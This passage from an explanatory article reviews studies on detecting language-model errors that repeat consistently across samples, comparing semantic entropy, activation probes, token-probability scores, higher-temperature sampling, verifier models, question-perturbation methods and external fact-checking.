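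To reduce the circularity, the study keeps the two groups but scores the full responses in other ways. One score measures how many words the responses share, and another compares their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. The gap between the two kinds of error shrinks to 0.13–0.29 with the first score and 0.08–0.26 with the second, but remains in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

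These scores still come from the same responses that define the groups. A stricter test uses 18 LLaDA samples per question, nine to define the group and the other nine to compute the score. The gap in word overlap is then 0.31 on TriviaQA, about 0.14 on HotpotQA (whose questions combine facts from several articles) and about 0.07 on PopQA (a set of short factual questions). On PopQA, the gap measured with embeddings is only 0.02. These estimates are rough because the test uses only 50 questions per dataset.

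A final test uses signals from a single run of a diffusion model instead of comparing samples. These signals include how early each word of the answer becomes fixed and how confident the model is at that point. A classifier trained on them reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79 on Ghost errors and 0.64 to 0.89 on Flickering ones. The difference between the two error types was statistically significant on all three datasets for LLaDA, but only on PopQA for Dream.

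Some Ghost errors are not falsehoods. In one of the study's examples, Llama responds three times that there are several St George's Cathedrals and that it cannot determine which one the question refers to. Such refusals were rare in the diffusion models, but the study gives no count for the other two models.

### A trace in the activations

Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's own activations may not be enough to detect repeated errors. But their results also suggest that the activations contain some trace of the error even when the model's answers show no doubt. On repeated errors, the probe trained on the same dataset scored 0.75 to 0.86, well above guessing. The probe trained on the other dataset still scored 0.69 to 0.79, so it cannot have relied only on the peculiarities of one set of questions.

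It is less clear what this trace consists of. The probe may detect that the model processes a false claim differently from a true one. It may also recognize the kinds of question that the model tends to get wrong, which would raise the AUROC without helping to choose between two answers to the same question. A comparison with a probe that reads only the question would help to separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include one. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, a probe ranked true answers above false ones for the same question, which is better evidence that a probe can detect information about the answer itself.

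The probe also had an advantage it would lack in ordinary use, because all the wrong answers in its training set for this test were repeated errors. A probe trained on a natural mixture of errors might learn mainly from varying ones and do worse on repeated ones.

A detector that does better than chance can still miss many errors. *The Detectability Gap* combines several kinds of signal, including those from within a run, in one detector for LLaDA. On TriviaQA, with a threshold that allows false alarms on up to 30% of right answers, it finds 92% of the Flickering errors but only 58% of the Ghost errors.

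### Adding token probabilities

API users usually cannot read a model's activations, but some APIs return token probabilities. *From Tokens to Semantics*, by researchers at the bank BNY, tests whether these probabilities help detect errors when the samples agree. It compares 13 detectors on seven datasets, using GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, usually with ten samples at T = 1.

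Depending on the dataset, all the samples fell into a single meaning group on 39% to 99% of the questions that the model got wrong, so their semantic entropy was 0. These percentages probably overstate how often the model repeated exactly the same error, because the program groups responses by the similarity of their embeddings and can put two responses that differ in one date or amount in the same group. The 99% figure comes from summaries of invented financial texts, which the researchers had filled with similar names and numbers.

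For questions with a single group, the study examines a score called TopK:

TopK = average token entropy + variance of the samples' average log-probabilities

The first term measures how evenly the model divides probability among its leading candidates for each token. The second measures how much the model's confidence differs between samples. The median TopK score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of wrong answers scored below the median right answer. With an uninformative signal, about 50% would, so TopK is fairly useful on some datasets and uninformative on others.

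The study also tests two detectors that combine both kinds of signal. The Gated detector uses semantic entropy when there are several meaning groups and a classifier trained on token probabilities when there is only one. The Stacked detector gives both kinds of signal to one classifier for every question. A version of Stacked had the best or joint-best score in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, and came within 0.05 of the best in 20.

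Neither combined method detected errors well when the responses agreed almost completely. On GPT-4.1-mini's financial summaries, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.50, both combined methods scored below 0.59, and the best detector, TopK, scored 0.61. For GPT-5.4 on the same dataset, a score that measures small differences between responses instead of grouping them reached 0.75. Some of the apparent agreement may therefore come from the grouping rather than the model. The study doesn't report separate results for errors where all the responses fall into one group, so its AUROCs cannot show how well the combined methods detect repeated errors.

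### Sampling at a higher temperature for detection

A system can use one temperature to write an answer and another to test it. For example, it can send the user the greedy answer and draw extra samples at T = 1 for the detector alone. The user never sees these samples, so mistakes in them do no direct harm, and the samples may include an alternative answer that would be missed at a lower temperature. Developers don't have this option with models that no longer accept a temperature setting.

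More variety helps only if it increases disagreement more for wrong answers than for right ones. The three invented questions from earlier show how this can fail. The model's first-ranked answer is wrong on A and B and right on C. Their semantic entropies, calculated from the exact probabilities, are:

| T | A, wrong | B, wrong | C, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
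| 2 | 2.06 | 1.29 | 1.83 |

At T = 2, ten samples on question B would almost certainly include more than one answer, but the samples on question C would vary even more. At all three temperatures, the detector would rate the falsehood in B as safer than the truth in C.

Raising the sampling temperature did not reliably improve detection in two sets of measurements. *From Tokens to Semantics* tested temperatures from T = 0.3 to T = 1.2 and found that the best one depended on the dataset. On AmbigQA, whose questions have several valid answers, the average AUROC of the Stacked detectors was 0.70 at T = 0.5 and 0.46 at T = 1.2. On HotpotQA, it was 0.63 at T = 0.5 and 0.71 at T = 1.2. Even on HotpotQA, the share of questions whose sampled answers all fell into one meaning group dropped only from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose.

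Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, tested a narrower range of temperatures, T = 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They ran four sampling-based detectors on TriviaQA answers from four versions of Llama 3.2 3B: the original chat model and three versions fine-tuned (trained further) on questions from the same dataset. Between T = 0.6 and T = 1, the AUROC rose in 13 of the 16 combinations of version and detector and fell in three. The average change was a gain of 0.01, and individual changes ranged from −0.018 to +0.032. For the original model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.816 at T = 0.6, 0.826 at T = 0.8 and 0.821 at T = 1.

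Both studies pool all errors, so sampling at a higher temperature might still help detect repeated errors where the wrong answer is only just likely enough to appear in every sample. An answer with a probability of 95.5% at T = 0.5 would appear in all ten samples 63% of the time. With only two possible answers, raising the temperature to T = 1 would reduce that to 14%. But the same increase would also make the samples disagree on many right answers.

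The main experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that detection can improve when samples vary less in form. Fine-tuning raised semantic entropy's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.81 to between 0.85 and 0.87, although accuracy rose by only a few percentage points. It also reduced the standard deviation of answer length from 4.3 tokens to about 1.6. Prompting the original model with examples of short answers made its answers shorter but no more uniform in length, and detection did not improve. These results fit the idea that irrelevant variation in wording obscures disagreement about facts, although fine-tuning may also have changed the model in other ways that affect detection.

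Many confident errors remained after fine-tuning. On another set of questions, 34.7% of the original model's errors had below-median uncertainty, according to a score based on the answer's probability. Fine-tuning lowered this share by at most about five percentage points.

### Checking with a second model

Resampling the same model draws on the same probabilities that produced the error, while a second model has its own. Tan and colleagues pass the question and the first model's answer through a second model, called a verifier, and train another probe on the verifier's activations. The combined score is

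score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × verifier's probe

They choose the weight λ by testing values from 0 to 1 on separate validation questions. The verifier processes the existing answer without writing its own, so the check takes a single pass.

Adding the verifier improved detection of repeated errors in all eight test sets, with an average gain of 0.06 for probes trained on the same dataset. For probes trained on the other dataset, the average rose from 0.75 to 0.83. The verifier was Qwen2.5 14B, except for answers that model had written, which Llama 3.1 70B checked. The verifier was always larger than the model it checked, so part of the gain may come from its greater knowledge.

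A further test used several verifiers to check Qwen2.5 7B's repeated errors on SciQ. The model's own probe scored 0.825.

| Verifier | Verifier alone | Combined | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

The small verifiers were slightly worse than the original model's probe when used alone, but adding them improved the combined score by only 0.01 and 0.02. This suggests that a second perspective helps even when it is not more accurate. The large verifiers helped more, and the combined score depended almost entirely on them. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best weight for the original model's probe was zero. A developer who can run such a large verifier could also have it answer the question.

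A second model can be useful even when it doesn't know the right answer. In *The Detectability Gap*, LLaDA and Dream answered the same 600 questions, and LLaDA made Ghost errors on 275 of them. On those 275, Dream gave at least one right answer in 27 cases, three different wrong answers in 181 and a Ghost error of its own in 67. When asked for Dickens's final, unfinished novel, for example, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles. Dream's disagreement would be a useful warning, provided that it disagrees less often when LLaDA is right. The study's counts don't show whether it does, because the study sorts a model's answers by agreement only when all three are wrong.

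One model's Ghost errors are also weak predictors of the other's. LLaDA and Dream both failed on 347 questions, and on these LLaDA made 248 Ghost errors and Dream made 84. If the two sets were unrelated, they would overlap on about 60 questions, and they actually overlapped on 67.

### Changing the question

Some errors may depend on a misleading word in the question. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four types of error and proposes a kind of detector for each. The table also gives the share of Llama 3.1 8B's errors that the paper assigns to each type on TriviaQA and on ScientistQA, which asks the model to choose between two scientists.

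| Type of error | Proposed detector | TriviaQA | ScientistQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | Disagreement, probe or external evidence | 37.4% | 43.0% |
| The model has learned a false fact | External evidence | 47.6% | 5.4% |
| Part of the question misleads it | Changed question | 11.2% | 34.7% |
| Its reasoning is unstable | Disagreement or probe | 2.4% | 15.3% |

A model can repeat an error because it learned a falsehood or because the question is misleading. In one example, the model must choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records and was not associated with the All-Stars. The second condition rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him, perhaps because it associates him more strongly with the record label.

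To detect such errors, the method neutralizes one word or phrase at a time by replacing its internal representation with an average one. It measures how this changes the model's preference between the two answers, removes the most influential phrase, and repeats the measurements on the rest. Removing a misleading phrase should reveal support for the other answer if the model was wrong, while removing a useful clue should mainly make the model less certain if it was right. A trained classifier uses these changes to predict whether the original answer was wrong.

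The second round is needed because a large change in the model's preference after removing one phrase is not itself a sign of error. Removing a key phrase changed the preference by an average of 0.45 when the model's answer was wrong and 0.50 when it was right.

This detector had an AUROC of 0.910 on ScientistQA questions where a separate test indicated that the model knew the relevant facts. On the same questions, semantic entropy scored 0.518 and SAPLMA, a probe, scored 0.671. The new detector's score fell to 0.794 on all ScientistQA questions, as expected if it works best when the model knows the answer but is misled.

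The TriviaQA result fits this explanation less well. Misleading questions account for only 11% of the errors there, yet the detector scored 0.949. Either it also detects other signs of error or the type labels are inaccurate. Tong and colleagues do not report separate AUROCs for each type, or for errors that repeat in every sample.

The method also requires a lot of computation. It tests an average of 74 altered versions of each question, which took 2.7 seconds per question on one A100 graphics processor. Choosing promising phrases in advance reduced this to 39 versions and 1.7 seconds. The method requires access to the model's internals and an alternative answer for comparison. For mathematics and reading questions, another language model had to supply that alternative.

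Simply rephrasing a question is a much weaker test. If the model has learned a false fact, it may give the same false answer to the new wording, as Lin and colleagues' tests with reworded questions suggested.

### External evidence and shared falsehoods

Detecting a learned falsehood requires evidence from outside the model. Tong and colleagues tested MiniCheck, a program that judges whether a text supports a claim. On ScientistQA, its AUROC was 0.987 when it had the scientists' full profiles and compared the evidence for both answers. Checking can therefore work very well when a reliable source contains the needed facts. The same version scored 0.823 on TriviaQA and only 0.506 on school mathematics, where the error is usually in a calculation and there may be no fact to look up.

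Evidence matters most when two models share a falsehood, because the second model may mark the first one's error as correct. Tan and colleagues found little overlap between two companies' models, but models with more similar training may overlap more. The same may happen with nonexistent package names like those that all five models in Churilov's study generated.

External sources can contain the same falsehoods. If a model learned a popular misconception from web pages, a web search may return similar pages that appear to confirm it. To catch these errors, a checker needs a source independent of those pages, such as an official list of capitals for the question about Australia.
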